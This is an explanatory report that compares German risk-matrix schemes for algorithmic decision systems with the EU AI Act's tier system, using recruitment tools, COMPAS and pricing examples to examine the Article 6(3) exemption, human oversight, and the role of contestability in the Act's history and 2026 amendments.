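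Heesen and colleagues did not divide their matrix into classes. They think nobody can yet measure the possible damage to society, or even describe it reliably, and that setting fixed levels would need more research and public debate. This is candid, but it means regulators can't use the matrix to decide which duties to impose, only which considerations to weigh.

The ethicist Peter Dabrock, one of the experts interviewed in the white paper, doubts that the problem has a solution. A system's risk depends on what it goes on to learn and where people use it. Rules dense enough to cover both would, he argues, obstruct innovation, while a rating fixed in advance might give people a false sense of security. He would rely more on liability and on people's power to check how others use their data. Another contributor, Detlef Houdeau of the chipmaker Infineon, wants an opt-out in every case and more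 options for individuals as the risk rises. In the matrix, however, an opt-out lowers the rating, so the white paper treats it both as a reason for lighter regulation and as something that riskier systems need most.

### Two risks, three colours

Müller, Schüßler and Kirchner (2020), in *Die Regulierung Künstlicher Intelligenz*, instead divide risk into system-related risk, which comes from the technology, and application-related risk, which comes from the field in which people use it. System-related risk includes bias, opacity and the capacity to change during use, since a system that keeps learning may stop working as it did when inspectors approved it. Application-related risk is higher for a self-driving car than for a dating app because the car endangers more important interests, even though both are algorithmic decision systems.

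The combination of harm and dependence puts a system in a green, yellow or red zone. Systems in the green zone are subject to light measures, those in the yellow zone to stronger ones, and those in the red zone to a ban or strict regulation. Possible measures include compulsory insurance for operators, a register for a particular sector, supervision by an authority, and a live interface that raises an alarm when the system reaches a critical limit. Müller and colleagues think the extent of the duties should also depend on whether a system is fully or partly automated, but neither axis covers automation.

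The Weizenbaum Institute's *An AI test for Europe* (2021) presents this matrix as an alternative to the Data Ethics Commission's pyramid and works through two examples. The first is a dating app with a high system-related risk, because it has so many parameters that people can hardly interpret its results. But its users chose it freely and, according to the institute, need not fear physical or financial damage, so the app is in the green zone. This understates the risk, since users sometimes meet fraudsters. Still, the example shows that a very opaque system can avoid heavy regulation if little depends on it.

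The second example is COMPAS, software that American judges use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It starts in the red zone because both its application-related risk and its system-related risk are high. Application-related risk is high because the scores can influence bail and probation, and the state applies the software, so defendants cannot avoid it. System-related risk is high because COMPAS uses 137 parameters and researchers found that it overestimated the risk of reoffending for people of colour. Krafft and Zweig add that it is wrong about 80% of the offenders it rates as high risk for violent reoffending.

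Other researchers found that using fewer parameters could reduce the distortion and make such a score easier to understand. The Weizenbaum Institute suggests that such a redesign could in theory move COMPAS from red to yellow. One strength of the matrix is that it draws attention to something a developer can fix. But the defendant's liberty is still at stake after the redesign, and she is no more able to refuse the score. A simpler model might help her lawyer dispute it, but the matrix's risk rating would fall even if the court was unwilling to consider the challenge.

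### What the second axes count

The matrix by Müller and colleagues has no separate axis for dependence. Its application-related rating reflects both harm and whether people use the system voluntarily or cannot avoid its use by the state. The table therefore uses that axis to compare this matrix with the other three.

| Scheme | Axis that covers dependence | Opt-out | Appeal | Override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
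| Krafft and colleagues | Scope for agency loss | Yes, as the ability to switch | No | Yes, as human review of the output |
| AI Ethics Impact Group | Dependence on the decision | Yes, as switchability | Yes, as redress | Yes, as control |
| Heesen and colleagues | Individual's freedom of action | Yes, with market structure and the practical ability to choose | Yes, as legal remedies and reversibility | Yes, if a user can confirm or revoke the output |
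| Müller and colleagues | Application-related risk, which also includes harm | Yes, as voluntary use | No | No; automation affects the duties separately |

All four matrices count some form of opt-out, but only two count an appeal. Krafft and colleagues leave out appeals, which is surprising because Heesen and colleagues describe the second axis of the 2019 version as the possibility of repairing damage or obtaining a new assessment after a wrong judgement. Krafft and colleagues may leave them out because they doubt that individuals, who lack the time and expertise, can usually hold a system to account, and want institutions to do it instead. That is a fair reason not to rely on appeals, although switching takes time and knowledge too.

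### An appeal but no exit

The state agency might give the teacher it rejected written reasons, and an independent panel might be able to overturn the ranking within two weeks. A bank that hears no appeals might refuse someone else a loan, but ten other lenders would consider him tomorrow. It is not obvious which of them depends more on the decision they received.

For Krafft and colleagues it is the teacher, and the panel makes no difference to her rating. This seems wrong, because a teacher with a quick and independent panel is surely less at the agency's mercy than one without. The AI Ethics Impact Group and Heesen and colleagues would give credit for the panel, but neither has a rule for weighing an appeal against an exit. An assessor could choose among at least three:

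- One good way out is enough. The teacher and the borrower then both have low dependence. But an agency could achieve a low rating for a system that nobody can avoid simply by running an appeals panel.
- Every missing way out counts. Both people then have high dependence. So does the customer of the clothes service, who can return anything she dislikes but has no appeals procedure.
- A strength in one respect makes up for a weakness in another. Both people then end up in the middle, where the rating no longer shows that one needs an exit and the other an appeal.

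The teacher could therefore be placed at the bottom, middle or top of the axis, depending on a choice the schemes do not make. The AI Ethics Impact Group concedes "a certain degree of vagueness" in drawing the boundaries and wants people from many disciplines to settle them. It is much stricter about its ethics label, where a good result on one indicator cannot make up for a bad result on another. It points out that checking a system for bias achieves nothing if nobody acts on the findings. The group does not say whether the same principle applies to dependence.

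Systems with the same rating also carry the same duties, even though the teacher and the borrower need different things. The teacher needs the agency to keep records that her panel can examine. The borrower would gain more from figures that let him compare how different lenders treat people like him. A duty to open the system to black-box testing might help both a little, but it would not provide those records or figures.

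The AI Ethics Impact Group defends a single axis by comparing its matrix to criminal law, which cannot list a sentence for every conceivable case. A regulator has to sort many systems quickly, and most are probably easy to place because the different ways out of a decision are all present or all absent. On this view, the teacher's case is an exception.

Her case may be fairly common. Public bodies often run systems that nobody can leave, but Heesen and colleagues say these bodies must be able to explain their automated decisions at any time and bear full responsibility for harmful results. Companies in competitive markets tend to be easy to leave but offer little formal appeal. The single axis is therefore likely to have trouble comparing state and private systems, which is one of its main purposes.

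A regulator could avoid the problem by rating opt-out, appeal and override separately and attaching duties to whichever is missing. This would be more accurate but much more complicated. Even if each is rated only as working or not working, there are eight combinations for every level of harm, and the regulator would need to decide which need different rules.

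## How does the EU AI Act assign a system to a tier?

Under the AI Act, the provider answers a series of yes-or-no questions, most of them about what the system is for, and the answers determine which duties apply. Nobody has to rate the system on a scale of harm or dependence.

| Test | What follows if the answer is yes | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Is it an AI system? | The tests continue; otherwise the Act does not apply | – |
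| Does it involve a prohibited practice? | A ban | 2 February 2025, or 2 December 2026 for the newest ban |
| Is it a product under Annex I, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment? | High-risk duties | 2 August 2028 |
| Does Annex III list its intended purpose? | High-risk duties, unless the exemption applies | 2 December 2027 |
| Does the Article 6(3) exemption apply? | The provider records its reasons and registers the system | 2 December 2027 |
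| Does Article 50 cover it? | Transparency duties, in addition to any others | 2 August 2026, with extra time for some older systems |

The most detailed guide to the high-risk tests is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Commission published the draft for comment on 19 May 2026 and does not appear to have adopted a final version. The guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They are still likely to shape how companies and regulators apply it, according to the law firm Freshfields' summary, *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026).

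Two tools for recruiters show how the tests work. One ranks applicants by how well their CVs match a job, while the other only converts CVs from different file formats into a standard layout.

### Is it an AI system, and is it banned?

The Act defines an AI system as one that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The European Commission notes that not every automated decision-making system meets this definition. For example, a yes-or-no filter on job applicants' right to work is probably outside the Act because it only applies a fixed rule, even though its rejections are as final as any others.

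The ranking tool learned from past hiring decisions, so it is an AI system. The Act does not apply to the converter if it follows fixed instructions for each file type, but if it uses a trained model to find the job titles and dates in a badly laid-out CV, the remaining tests apply.

The European Commission counts nine prohibited practices. Eight have been illegal since February 2025:

- harmful manipulation and deception
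- harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring
- predicting that an individual will commit a crime
- untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases
- emotion recognition in workplaces and schools
- using biometric data to infer certain protected characteristics
- real-time remote biometric identification by police in public places

Several of these bans have exceptions, and a system that falls under an exception is usually high-risk. For example, an employer may use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons, but then has to comply with the high-risk rules.

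The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, added a ninth ban that took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent. A provider breaks the rule if the system's purpose is to generate such material, or if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks adequate safeguards. The ban on intimate images is unusual because the affected person can make the same output lawful by explicitly consenting to it.

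Neither recruitment tool involves a prohibited practice. The ranking tool might if it also judged applicants' emotions from their faces in video interviews.

### Products that already need a safety check

Annex I lists EU safety laws for products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk by this route if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product must undergo a third-party conformity assessment (a check by an outside body).

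A component can count as a safety component because of its purpose or because of what happens when it fails. In Freshfields' example, a system that monitors gas concentration has a safety purpose. A system that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently has no safety purpose, but it may still qualify because its failure could lead to carbon monoxide or an explosion. To keep trivial software out of the tier, the 2026 amendment provides that software used only for matters such as convenience or user assistance is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

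The amendment also moved machinery into a separate part of Annex I, together with products such as aircraft. AI in these products can still be high-risk, but the laws for each sector will impose most of the duties on manufacturers. The European Parliament and Council told the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where equally protective sector rules can apply instead of the Act's requirements for other products.

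This route relies on older product laws to judge severity, since they already specify which goods are dangerous enough to need an outside check. That makes sense for burns and explosions, but it doesn't help assess the harm of unfair rejections. Neither recruitment tool is a product of this kind, so both must next be checked against Annex III.

### What is the system for?

Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A system in one of these areas is high-risk under the annex only if its use is listed there. The list is exhaustive, although the Commission can amend it under certain conditions. In education, for example, software that assigns a grade affecting a student's future is typically high-risk, while software that gives feedback during a course generally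 is not, according to Freshfields.

A system's tier depends on its intended purpose, which the provider sets out in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. This gives the provider a good deal of control over the tier, but the European Commission tries to limit that control. A provider can't avoid the high-risk tier by ruling out high-risk uses in its terms of service if its sales material promotes them. The same applies if it presents a general-purpose system as suitable for almost anything. A customer who puts a lower-tier system to a high-risk use can legally become its provider and take on the provider's duties.

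The tier can also depend on whom the user is working for. The Commission gives the example of an accounting firm that uses AI to meet its legal duty to detect money laundering. The firm is acting on its own behalf, so the system is not high-risk under the heading of law enforcement. It could be if a police force had outsourced similar work to the firm.

The ranking tool is clearly on the list, because Annex III covers recruitment, including the filtering and ranking of candidates. The converter's classification may depend on how the provider markets it. It is not high-risk if the provider sells it as an ordinary office tool for any kind of document, because recruitment is then not its intended purpose. If the provider sells it to employers for processing job applications, it is arguably on the list and needs the exemption to avoid the high-risk tier.

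A list of uses is quicker to apply than a matrix, but cruder. A tool that ranks applicants for weekend work in a café is in the same tier as one that ranks surgeons. A hiring tool also stays in that tier even if the employer reopens any rejection within two days.

### Why adding a human does not lower the tier

The tier depends on a system's intended purpose, so a tool for ranking job applicants stays in the high-risk tier even if a recruiter makes the final decision. In paragraph 70 of the draft, the European Commission rejects the argument that the recruiter's role makes such a tool harmless. Article 14 requires human oversight for high-risk systems, so adding oversight cannot move a system to a lower tier. If it did, the provider would no longer have to offer that oversight.

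Human review of the output lowers a system's rating in the matrix by Krafft and colleagues, but not its tier under the Commission's rule. The Commission's rule is less fair to careful employers, because a tool whose rankings recruiters check one by one gets the same tier as a tool whose rankings they accept without looking. But the provider has to determine the tier before it sells the tool, when it cannot know how its customers will behave. The British regulator also found that some employers describe tools as decision support when the tools in fact make the decisions, which is another reason not to rely on promises of human review.

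Human involvement can still matter indirectly. Paragraph 71 allows the provider to cite it as evidence that the system performs only a narrow or preparatory task, or only improves work that a human has already completed. For example, if recruiters read every converted CV in full, this supports the provider's claim that the converter merely prepares files. But even if they read the ranked CVs just as carefully, the ranking tool has still evaluated the applicants. Evidence of human involvement therefore helps the provider only if it helps show that the software itself does little.

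### The Article 6(3) exemption

A system on the Annex III list can be exempt from the high-risk tier if it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. Recital 53, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes such a system as one that does not affect the substance, and therefore the outcome, of the decision. The Act sets out four conditions for this exemption, and a system has to meet only one of them.

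The condition most relevant to the converter is that the system performs a **narrow procedural task**. The European Commission gives the example of software that sorts school applications by the grade applied for. Another example is visa software that turns scans into searchable text, puts documents into fixed folders and marks exact duplicates. It would lose the exemption if it hid documents, labelled them "useful" or "less useful", or assessed the applicant's credibility. The Commission also accepts software that detects incomplete forms so that officials can return them. This seems generous, because an applicant whose complete form is returned by mistake could miss a deadline.

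A system can also qualify if it **improves the result of completed human work**. It might point out contradictions in a finished report or link the report's conclusions to the evidence. It must not materially change the result, or change the rights or the legal or economic position of the people affected. Software that checks an official's decision and proposes a substantially different one does not meet this condition.

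Software that **detects patterns in past decisions** may play a larger part. It might find that a teacher's latest grades are out of line with her earlier ones, or that officials have treated similar benefit claims differently. A human may then change a decision because of what the software found. But the original assessment must be complete before the software is used, and the software may only compare decisions, not propose a new assessment. A human must also review the case properly, considering both the evidence behind the original decision and the software's finding. Although this condition requires human review, the Commission leaves the condition out of its general statement on when human involvement matters.

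The remaining condition covers a **preparatory task**, such as indexing or searching documents before anyone assesses them. The Commission's example is software that shows an official the legal provisions and internal guidelines relevant to a benefits decision, which is general information the official can use in many cases. If the software recommends what to do with a particular claim, the Commission regards its role as decisive, even if the official is free to disagree.

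### Task or effect?

Because the four conditions describe tasks and "materially influence" describes an effect, a system may meet a condition and still have that effect. The Commission says a provider who meets one of the conditions does not have to assess the risk of harm separately, and it accepts that some risks may remain. It also wants providers to read the conditions narrowly and in light of the "materially influence" test.

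Suppose the converter often loses the qualifications of applicants whose CVs have two columns, and recruiters reject some of them as a result. The converter has not evaluated anyone, and the Act lists turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task. The draft does not settle whether such errors amount to material influence. A provider could reasonably call them defects in a procedural tool, but the distinction would matter little to a rejected applicant.

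Providers cannot avoid the high-risk tier by dividing a system into parts that look harmless. If one company sells the converter and the ranking tool as a package, the Commission treats them as a single high-risk system, and it applies the same principle to AI agents that work together. A separate converter can keep its exemption only if it does not feed into outputs that materially influence individual cases. Read literally, this condition could deny the exemption to a converter whose files go straight into another company's ranking software. The converter's provider may not know about that use, so the final guidelines would need to explain how far its responsibility extends.

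### Profiling rules out the exemption

A system on the Annex III list is always high-risk if it profiles people, even if it meets one of the four conditions for exemption. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work.

The ranking tool profiles applicants because it uses their CVs to estimate how well they would do a job. It would also fail the other conditions, because the European Commission considers scoring and ranking to be more than a procedural task, and evaluating a particular case to be more than preparation. The converter does not profile anyone as long as it only rearranges what the CV contains.

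A system can use personal data without profiling people. The Commission notes that simply classifying people by age, sex or height is not necessarily profiling, because it may involve no prediction or judgement. Similarly, customs software that estimates whether a shipment breaks the rules does not profile people if it evaluates the goods.

A system can lose the exemption by profiling someone other than the person the decision is about. In another of the Commission's examples, software looks for deviations from a company's past recruitment decisions, which might qualify as detecting patterns. But because it also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews, it is profiling them and loses the exemption, even if it never evaluates an applicant.

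The exemption therefore covers few of the most controversial algorithmic decision systems, because nearly all of them evaluate people. It mainly benefits software that handles documents related to a decision.

### Who checks the provider's answer?

The provider decides for itself whether its system qualifies for exemption from the high-risk tier. Before putting the system on the market, the provider has to record the system's purpose, why Annex III covers it, which condition for exemption it meets and why, and why it does not profile anyone. A market surveillance authority can ask for this record at any time.

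The provider also has to register the exempted system in an EU database. The Commission's 2025 amendment proposal would have abolished this duty, but Parliament and the Council kept it in a simpler form, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a legal briefing on the negotiations. They deleted two items from the required entry, a short summary of the provider's reasons and the list of countries where the system is available. Outsiders can therefore no longer see why a provider considers its system exempt, though they can still see which condition it relies on.

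An authority that disagrees with a provider's classification can order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules, and can impose penalties if the provider misclassified the system to avoid them. But the authority first has to find the doubtful cases, and the shorter database entries will make these harder to spot for anyone who wants to alert it. The European Commission encourages organisations that buy AI systems to consult the database, though a buyer that benefits from the lighter rules has no obvious reason to question the classification.

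The provider's answer also matters to the people the system affects. If the provider concludes that the system is not high-risk, the high-risk duties do not apply to the provider or the deployer. These include the duty to tell people that a system is helping to make decisions about them. The right to an explanation in Article 86 does not apply either, because it covers only certain decisions based on high-risk systems.

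### What high-risk status requires

The ranking tool's provider has to manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable training data, write technical documentation, enable the system to keep logs and give deployers clear instructions. The tool has to be accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose. The provider also needs a quality management system and has to monitor how the tool performs after sale. Before selling the tool, the provider assesses whether it complies, signs a declaration that it does, adds the CE mark and registers it. Providers do the assessment themselves for nearly all Annex III systems, including those used in recruitment, and only some biometric systems need an outside body to do it.

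Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it is not working properly
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
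- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

The provider can build in some of these oversight measures and leave others to the deployer. A ranking tool might show which parts of a CV affected the score and let a recruiter move an applicant up the list. The employer, as deployer, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 requires that a recruiter be able to reject a ranking, but it does not require her to examine each one. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where two competent people generally have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

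The employer also has to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the tool, keep its logs for at least six months, and inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them. It has to tell applicants that it is using the tool to make or help make decisions about them. If the exemption applies, the converter's provider only has to record its assessment and register the converter.

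### When the rules apply

The high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026. An amending act, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. One reason was that providers lacked technical standards they could follow to show compliance. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's research service.

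Parliament adopted its position on the amending regulation on 16 June 2026, according to the official record, the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Parliament's press release gives the vote as 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. The regulation records the Council's decision on 29 June and is dated 8 July. The research service dates the adoption to 29 May, which is too early.

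Many ranking tools may remain outside the high-risk rules even after December 2027, because the rules apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after that deadline. The European Parliament and Council explain that selling one unit before the deadline is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. A company could sell its ranking tool to a single employer in November 2027 and keep selling the same version to others for years. Frequent updates will probably bring many tools under the rules sooner, depending on what counts as a significant change. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

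### Transparency duties and the pyramid

Article 50 applies to systems that interact with people or generate content, whatever their tier. Providers must make sure people know when they are talking to a machine, and must mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and tell people when emotion recognition is being used on them. These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers whose generative systems were already on the market by then had until 2 December to mark the content, but this extension did not cover the other transparency duties, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

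As described, neither recruitment tool is subject to the transparency duties. But if the ranking tool interviewed applicants through a chatbot, it would have to meet those duties as well as the high-risk ones.

The interviewing tool would belong on two levels of the European Commission's well-known pyramid of the Act, although a pyramid suggests that each system belongs on only one. The four levels are unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or no risk, with "limited" standing for the transparency duties. Permitted emotion recognition systems are normally on two levels as well, since Annex III lists them and Article 50 requires disclosure.

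Exempted systems fall outside the tiers and form a separate class of systems that perform minor tasks in areas where decisions can do serious harm. The converter, for example, is not high-risk, but its provider must record and register it, unlike the provider of an ordinary spam filter. It is not in the "limited" tier either, because it neither interacts with people nor generates content that could deceive them.

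The European Parliament's version of the pyramid calls the lowest level "not regulated", which is also a little misleading, because Article 4 requires providers and deployers of all AI systems to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. The duty is light, especially since the 2026 amendment made clear that it does not guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

The pyramid fairly summarizes the Act as banning a few practices, regulating some uses heavily and leaving most systems largely alone, but providers need a more exact account. A permitted system can be high-risk, exempted or neither, and in each case the transparency duties may or may not apply, which makes six possible combinations. Separate rules, based on what a model can do, apply to general-purpose AI models.

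## What part did contestability play in the making of the Act's tiers?

When the European Commission changes Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, it has to consider whether people can refuse a system's output or appeal against it. Contestability can therefore influence which uses are on the list. It does not affect how a provider classifies a particular system, so the provider of a tool that ranks job applicants does not have to ask whether applicants can refuse the ranking or appeal against it.

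### How the Commission can change the list

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7* reproduces the rules for changing Annex III. Under Article 7(1), the Commission can add or modify a high-risk use through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that is quicker to adopt than an amendment to the Act. The use must belong to one of the eight areas already in Annex III. It must also pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least equal to the risk from systems already on the list. Under Article 7(3), the Commission can remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, as long as this does not lower the overall level of protection in EU law.

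The comparison with existing entries is vague, because the list includes both police lie detectors and tools that target job advertisements. A new use might be riskier than targeted job advertising but less risky than a lie detector, and Article 7 does not specify which entry to compare it with.

Cabral, in *Rethinking the List-Based Approach to High-Risk Systems Under the AI Act*, considers the restriction to eight areas the main weakness of this procedure. If a dangerous use emerges outside those areas, the Commission cannot add it, however serious the harm, and the EU has to pass new legislation. Cabral points out that even a narrow amendment to the EU's Cybersecurity Act took more than a year and a half. Parliament wanted to let the Commission add whole areas, but the final text only requires the Commission to report, by August 2028 and every four years after that, on whether the areas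 need extending.

The 2026 amendment seems to have delayed even the limited power in Article 7. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the article applies to Annex III only from 2 December 2027, when the high-risk duties also start to apply.

### The criteria that concern contestability

Article 7(2) lists eleven criteria for judging how risky a use is. Six cover the system's purpose, its data, how widely people use it, the harm it has already done, the harm it could do, and its benefits. The other five concern contestability. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which sets the institutions' drafts side by side, shows that four of these were already in the Commission's 2021 proposal and that Parliament added the one on override.

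| What the Commission considers | Related power | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| How autonomously the system acts, and whether a human can override a harmful decision or recommendation | Override | Parliament's 2023 position |
| How far people depend on the outcome, especially if they cannot reasonably opt out for practical or legal reasons | Opt-out | 2021 proposal |
| Whether there is an imbalance of power, or people are vulnerable in relation to the deployer | All three, indirectly | 2021 proposal; Parliament made the imbalance of power a ground in its own right |
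| How easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome with the technical means available | Appeal | 2021 proposal; Parliament wanted technical means of correction to count |
| Whether EU law already provides effective redress, not counting claims for damages | Appeal | 2021 proposal |

These are the same considerations that the German matrices put on their second axes. According to the Act's preamble, which Cabral quotes, the criteria for future changes were also used for the original list. Contestability therefore had at least a formal role in choosing the first high-risk uses, although the Act gives no ratings for them.

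The criterion on reversibility has an exception for outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights, which never count as easy to correct or reverse. The Commission can add a use only if it threatens one of those three things, so reversibility can hardly ever count in a system's favour. In the 2021 proposal, the exception covered only health and safety, so a bank that wrongly refused a loan could have argued that it would reopen the file within two days. Under the final text, that argument fails if the refusal was discriminatory.

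The criterion on redress is narrow in a different way, because it covers only redress that EU law provides. An appeals panel that an employer sets up voluntarily does not count. The criterion also excludes damages, which makes sense because money paid years later does not give an applicant the job or undo the months a claimant spent without a benefit.

Article 7 has no formula for combining the criteria. The Commission only has to take all of them into account, so it has the same freedom as an assessor using one of the matrices.

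### Would individual pricing qualify?

An online clothes shop might use software to estimate the most each customer would pay and set individual prices accordingly. Annex III does not list this use, although it does list the pricing of life and health insurance.

Several criteria suggest a high risk. The software sets prices without an employee checking them before the customer sees them. There is an imbalance of power, because the shop may know the customer's browsing history and address while she does not know what others pay. The harm per purchase is small, but it could affect millions of people, and it might fall mostly on one group, such as customers who struggle to compare prices.

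Other criteria suggest a low risk. A customer can buy her coat elsewhere, although she may not realise that she should, and going elsewhere helps less if other shops use similar software. A refund easily reverses an excessive price, but the exception for fundamental rights applies if the software charged members of an ethnic group more. EU consumer law already gives people 14 days to return most goods they buy online, and requires shops to tell customers if they have personalised a price automatically. Some customers also benefit from lower prices.

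Clothes shops do not belong to any of the eight areas. The closest is access to essential services, and a coat from a particular shop is not an essential service. The proposal would therefore fail before the Commission weighed any of the criteria.

Electricity is a better candidate, because households cannot do without it and may have few suppliers. The Commission would still need to show that the risk matched that of a system already on the list. A price that leaves a sick person without health insurance can do much more damage than a slightly higher electricity bill. The two risks would be much closer if there were evidence, for example, that the software consistently overcharged disabled customers.

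### From the White Paper to a fixed list

In its White Paper of February 2020, the Commission divided AI into high-risk systems and everything else. According to *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights!* (Grozdanovski and De Cooman, 2023), the classification depended mainly on the sector and on how people used the system there, though certain purposes could be high-risk as an exception. Under this test, a hospital's appointment software might not count as high-risk, even though healthcare is a risky sector. Parliament preferred an exhaustive list of sectors and uses, including recruitment, the grading of students and lending.

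The Commission's proposal of April 2021 also relied on a list. A system was high-risk if Annex III named its use, whatever part the system played in the decision. Companies could look up their duties without assessing risk, and a provider could not avoid those duties by arguing that its own product was harmless.

How the Commission chose the uses is less clear. Its sources included an external study, five closed expert webinars, a literature review and a collection of 132 AI use cases. Grozdanovski and De Cooman could not obtain the study or attend the webinars, so they examined the public consultations. The larger one drew 1,216 responses. About 38% of respondents wanted new legislation, 29% thought existing law might apply but have gaps, and fewer than 3% thought existing law was well suited to AI. Written comments generally favoured rules for particular sectors, but the Commission proposed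 one law covering all sectors. Grozdanovski and De Cooman conclude that the evidence had little influence on the Act's design.

This is better evidence that the Commission disregarded advice than that it chose the wrong uses. A consultation records the opinions of people who choose to respond and cannot show how often hiring software discriminates. Grozdanovski and De Cooman also recognise that rights violations are harder to quantify than physical injuries. They think the Commission relied instead on the EU's values and on consistency with existing EU law.

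In a study published by CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, Ebers similarly finds that the high-risk classification lacks adequate empirical support. CCIA has an interest in this conclusion, because a shorter list would mean fewer duties for the industry, but the Commission should still be able to answer it. The criteria on dependence may provide part of the answer. A benefits claimant cannot take her claim to another state, which can be established without accident statistics. This dependence is a reason to treat welfare software strictly, though it does not show how much harm such software does.

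### The 2023 dispute over exemptions

A list without exceptions puts a tool that converts CVs in the same tier as one that ranks applicants. Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, both wanted to exempt minor systems but proposed different tests.

In December 2022 the Council proposed to exempt a listed system if its output was "purely accessory" to a decision and therefore unlikely to create a significant risk. In June 2023 Parliament proposed that a listed system should be high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm. A provider who thought its system posed no such risk would have to notify a national authority, which would have three months to object. The provider could sell the system in the meantime, but faced a fine if it had classified the system wrongly.

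The Council's test concerned the role of the system's output, not what the affected person could do about it. Parliament's test was broad enough to include contestability, since a provider could have argued that the risk was small because people could easily refuse the system. But Parliament left the Commission to explain in guidelines when a risk was significant.

In September 2023 the Council's presidency suggested a compromise. Listed systems would be high-risk by default, but a provider could exempt one that performed a simple procedural task, supported a minor part of a human assessment, or did preparatory work for one. Systems that profiled people would always be high-risk. The provider would document its reasoning and register the system, and authorities could run checks and issue fines. Parliament wanted to give providers more flexibility.

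The presidency also offered to drop an exemption the Council had wanted for small companies that score people's credit or price life and health insurance, arguing that the effect on a person's rights does not depend on the company's size. A wrongful refusal from a small lender can be just as discriminatory as one from a large lender, though Krafft and colleagues might have seen some sense in the exemption, since a borrower can often leave a small lender for another.

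The negotiators met on 2 and 3 October but could not agree on the high-risk rules, as the Council of the EU recorded two weeks later.

Civil society groups wanted no exemption. In Amnesty International's *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act* (2023), 118 organisations objected that a company subject to the law could decide for itself whether the law applied. They predicted legal uncertainty, different interpretations in different countries, and authorities without the resources to check providers' claims. They also thought unscrupulous developers would gain an advantage over responsible ones.

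The objection was somewhat unfair to Parliament's draft, under which an authority would have received each claim and had time to dispute it. The objection fits the final Act better, because the compromise replaced notification with a register and left authorities to find doubtful cases themselves. However, the final conditions are more specific than "significant risk", and the rule on profiling keeps many of the systems that worried these groups in the high-risk tier.

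Digital Watch's *MEPs forge ahead with high-risk AI classification despite legal concerns* reports that Parliament's own legal office also criticised the exemptions, and that the leading members of Parliament kept them anyway. Digital Watch calls the lawyers' text a legal opinion, but in reply to a request recorded in Schmalenberger (2023), *The EU Parliament’s legal office opinion on high-risk classification ‘filters’*, Parliament said that its Legal Service had issued no formal opinion, only an informal paper dated 13 October.

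The revised draft had four conditions instead of three. It added systems that detect patterns in decisions and covered systems that improve human work. Later that month, the negotiators agreed on wording for Article 6, according to Morgan Lewis' *European Trilogue Session on EU AI Act Concludes with Questions Remaining* (2023). None of the conditions in the final Act depends on whether the affected person can opt out or appeal.

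### Would a test be better than a list?

The case for a test is that it can be more proportionate than the list, which imposes the same duties on minor and serious versions of a listed use but none of them on a dangerous system in an unlisted area. Cabral proposes that providers assess each system's effect on fundamental rights and classify it by the result. Uses now in Annex III would be high-risk unless the provider could show that the exemption applied.

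Cabral also disputes the usual view that a list gives companies more certainty. A company that spends years developing a product may find that lawmakers have changed the list by the time it is ready. With a stable test, it could estimate the product's tier at the start. Cabral cites the sudden appearance of special rules for general-purpose models as an example of the surprises a list can bring.

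This argument works best for companies that can predict how an authority would apply the test. Many may struggle to do so, since FRA found that people who work with high-risk AI often do not know how to assess its risks. Cabral also considers the objection that a test would give providers too much power. He replies that authorities could cooperate with providers and enforce the rules, but the 118 organisations doubted that authorities would have the resources this requires.

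A test would also give contestability more influence. A provider might add safeguards to bring a borderline system below the high-risk threshold, which Cabral sees as an advantage. The law would then have to allow the lower classification only while the provider keeps those safeguards.

The present Act allows some movement between classifying systems by a list and classifying them by a test. The Commission can add, change or delete the conditions for exemption through delegated acts, as long as they remain consistent with Annex III. In principle, it could add a condition for systems that people can freely refuse, although nothing in the negotiations suggests that it plans to.

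### What the 2026 amendment changed

The Commission proposed the amendment on 19 November 2025, and Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament passed Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026). The amendment reopened part of the 2023 bargain, which let providers exempt their own systems in return for safeguards that included registration. The Commission wanted to abolish registration for those systems.

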